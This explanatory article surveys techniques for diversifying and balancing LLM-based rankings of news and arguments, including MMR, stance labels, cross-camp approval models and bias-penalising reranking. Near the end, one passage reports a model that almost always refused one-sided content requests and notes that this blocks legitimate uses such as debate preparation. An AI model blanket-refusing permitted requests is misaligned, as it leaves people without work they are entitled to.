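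The study did not measure viewpoints, and its prompts did not mention fairness. A reasoning model told to balance the sides might do better with arguments, because an argument's stance is usually clear, whereas an article often doesn't reveal where its subject comes from.

### Which models vary their selections unprompted

A model might also give readers a wider range of texts without being told to. Arat and Sefer (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* with 345 clusters of news articles, each cut to eight about the same event. For each cluster, every model received the openings of the same eight articles and an instruction to rank them by relevance alone. The researchers then used embeddings to measure how similar the top-ranked articles were to one another.

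| Model | Similarity among top five, compared with BM25's choices | Compared with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.029 | +0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.008 (not significant) | +0.091 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.023 | +0.121 |

Llama chose more varied articles than BM25, the word-matching formula, and Arat and Sefer describe it as implicitly diversifying. But all three models, including Llama, chose articles that were more alike than a random five. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because articles relevant to the same query resemble each other. GPT-5-mini's selections were the most repetitive, so a developer shouldn't assume that a more capable model will provide variety. A varied selection isn't necessarily balanced either, because five articles can differ greatly in wording and all take the same side.

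### Diversity reranking

The usual way to reduce repetition is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998. It fills the page one text at a time. At each step, it gives every remaining text d the score

λ × relevance(d) − (1 − λ) × similarity(d, the most similar text already chosen)

and adds the text with the highest score. With λ = 1, only relevance counts, and lower values give more weight to novelty.

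Suppose the page already shows argument A, and λ is 0.7. B has relevance 0.85 and similarity 0.6 to A, so it scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.415. C has relevance 0.80 and similarity 0.2 to A, so it scores 0.50 and goes second. Sorting by relevance alone would have put B second, leaving the page with two arguments for the ban.

The method is fast and requires no further model runs, but its results depend on how the program measures similarity. C shares "tap", "water", "safe" and "ban" with A, and B shares all of these except "safe". A program that counts shared words could therefore treat C as repeating A more than B does, although C is the one that disagrees with A. The effect can also be small. In the study by Arat and Sefer, MMR with λ = 0.7 reduced the average word overlap between selected articles by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

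To balance the sides, the developer can base similarity on stance, setting it to 1 if the page already has a text on the same side and 0 if not. B then scores 0.295 and C scores 0.56. A simpler option is to reserve a set number of places for each side and fill them with that side's best texts. Both methods require a label for each text's stance.

### Reranking by stance

*Stance-Aware Re-Ranking for Non-factual Comparative Queries* (Reimer, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023) made an early, more modest attempt to use stance labels, for questions such as whether London or Paris is the better city. It took the top five results from each of 26 systems in the 2022 Touché competition and moved any text without a stance to the bottom. This did not control the balance between the sides, and it would rank a neutral overview lower.

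With perfect labels, the method significantly improved the relevance of all 26 rankings. With labels from GPT-3.5, which had an F1 score of 0.49 out of 1, the rankings still improved, but only six of the gains were significant. Reimer and colleagues added errors to the perfect labels and estimated that a detector would need an F1 of about 0.90 to improve the best ranking significantly. That ranking had little room to improve, since its nDCG rose from 0.76 to 0.78 with GPT-3.5's labels and to 0.79 with perfect ones. The threshold would also have been lower if the test had included more than 50 questions, because smaller gains would have been significant.

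Stance detection has probably improved since then. GPT-4.1 scored higher, at 0.664, on the perspective tasks in ArgBench, although the texts and labels differ too much for a direct comparison. Current models probably do even better, but a developer needs to check them on the product's texts.

Even good labels can leave a page unbalanced when the pool is uneven. If the detector labels 90% of each side correctly in the pool with 70 arguments for the ban and 30 against, it labels 66 arguments as supporting the ban, 63 of them correctly, and 34 as opposing it, seven of which actually support it. A page that takes five arguments at random from each group will average 5.8 for the ban and 4.2 against. With 75% accuracy, the split is 6.6 to 3.4, close to the pool's 7 to 3.

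### Approval across camps

Instead of labelling texts, a ranker can use readers' ratings and reward texts that people on both sides find helpful. The best-known example is Community Notes, the feature on X through which users add context to misleading posts. Its published model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor).

The mean is the average over all ratings, and the rater term is higher for people who rate everything generously. The two factors represent viewpoint. A rater tends to like a note when the factors have the same sign and dislike it when the signs differ. The note term is the approval left after the model accounts for viewpoint, and Community Notes uses it to decide which notes to show. The program infers the factors from who agrees with whom across many notes, without being told who belongs to which camp. The fitting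 process also penalises large note terms more than large factors, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where it can.

The same model could rank arguments. Suppose the mean is 0.4, all rater terms are 0, and the factor is +1 for supporters of the ban and −1 for opponents.

| Argument | Argument term | Argument factor | Predicted rating from supporters | Predicted rating from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
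| A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.00 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If nine supporters of the ban and one opponent rate arguments A and C, A has the higher average, 0.81 to 0.75. Ranking by the argument term puts C first, and adding more supporters wouldn't change that.

Critics object that such a system favours inoffensive claims. "We should think carefully about water policy" would upset nobody, while a sharp and accurate argument may annoy the side it criticises. The reply is that people rate whether a text is helpful, and a harmless text may not be. If both camps gave the bland sentence 0.5, its term would be only 0.1, well below C's. This answers the objection about bland claims but not about unwelcome truths, because when one camp rejects a well-supported claim, the model treats the disagreement as a difference in viewpoint, whatever the evidence.

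A ranker could reduce this problem by first fixing the number of places for each side, then using cross-camp approval only to choose within each side. Readers would then see the arguments for the ban that its opponents respect most and the arguments against it that its supporters respect most. The method still needs many ratings from both camps, so it can't rank a new argument. A single factor may also be too crude for disputes with more than two camps.

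### Reranking by stated goals

A developer can also decide which qualities a ranking should promote or demote. Menzner and Leidner, in *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank*, use a language model to find biased sentences in news articles and then score each article as

(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × (1 − bias).

Researchers added 85 articles they considered biased to a large collection of Reuters news and ran 40 searches. With BM25 as the search method and λ = 0.5, the added articles' share of the top ten fell by 41%, and the share of relevant results fell by 13%. With λ = 0.75, the shares fell by 73% and 34%. The researchers call the loss of relevance negligible, which seems too generous.

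All the planted articles came from Fox News, so the experiment can't show whether the method treats left-wing bias the same way. The bias score is the average of two numbers, the share of sentences that are biased and the mean strength of their bias. An article with one biased sentence out of 50, of strength 0.8, therefore scores 0.41, slightly more than the 0.40 for an article in which half the sentences are biased with a strength of 0.3. One quotation from an angry politician could push a neutral report down the list. If the method were used to rank arguments, which are supposed to take sides, it would penalise whichever side uses more loaded language.

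Menzner and Leidner expect the objection that a technology company shouldn't decide what counts as biased, and reply that search companies already decide what counts as relevant. They also acknowledge that a balanced mix of slanted articles may serve readers better than neutral ones alone.

Ghasemian and colleagues compared prompts that told three models how to rank videos. One prompt told the models only to match a viewer's history. Another also told them to broaden the range of topics and political views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. With the first prompt, a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. With the second, this fell to between 24% and 43%, compared with 48% in YouTube's own order. Videos that shared the viewer's politics also lost much of their advantage, but the range of political views in the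 top ten was no wider than YouTube's.

The added goals removed most of the models' gains in relevance to the viewer's interests, though the models still did about as well as YouTube or slightly better. Misclassification is a larger concern. GPT-4o mini classified videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and a check against human judgements found that 38% of the videos it put in this category did not belong there. A ranker that makes similar mistakes would demote ordinary political speech.

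This prompt worked better than the instruction not to be swayed by outlets' names, perhaps because it told the models what to look for and what to do when they found it. The experiment on X that moved hostile posts down people's feeds had a similarly specific target, and it also measured the effect on readers.

### Instructions written by readers

If readers write the instructions, no company has to choose the goals for everyone. Bluesky's Attie already builds feeds from users' instructions. A reader could ask for "the best arguments on both sides of the bottle ban, without insults", which a general setting for "balance" might not provide.

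Other users will ask for one side only. When Ghasemian and colleagues asked for partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always refused, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 complied. Those two models then gave more weight to a video's politics than to its topic on immigration, but still gave more weight to topic on abortion. Refusing one-sided requests also blocks some good ones. A supporter of the ban who asks for the strongest arguments against it wants to be challenged, and a student preparing for a debate may need one side's case.

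A product could instead follow the request and clearly label the feed as one-sided, or reserve a few places for the other side that the reader can turn off.

### Matching the correction to the cause

| Cause that a test reveals | Correction to try | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Input order changes the ranking | Combine shuffled rankings, or train the model as in DebiasFirst | Preferences that are the same in every order |
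| Source names change the ranking | Screen sources for accuracy, then hide the names | Outlets the model recognises from the text |
| The search misses one side | Search with the question worded in both directions | Arguments missing from the collection |
| The top texts repeat each other | MMR | Different texts on the same side |
| One side gets too many places | Set places for each side, using stance labels | Errors in the labels |
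| One camp supplies most of the ratings | Rank by approval across camps | Sound arguments that one camp rejects |
| The ranker promotes extreme or hostile texts | Name these qualities in the prompt and demote them | Ordinary texts that the model misjudges |

A preference for formal writing is harder to correct. In the invented test where formal arguments beat informal ones 70% of the time, shuffling the arguments and hiding names would change nothing. Reserving five places for each side would restore the balance between them, but argument D would still lose to more formal arguments against the ban. The developer could have a language model rewrite every argument in the same plain style, rank the copies and show readers the originals. None of these studies tried this, and it would work only if the rewriting kept each argument's meaning and didn't improve some arguments more than others.
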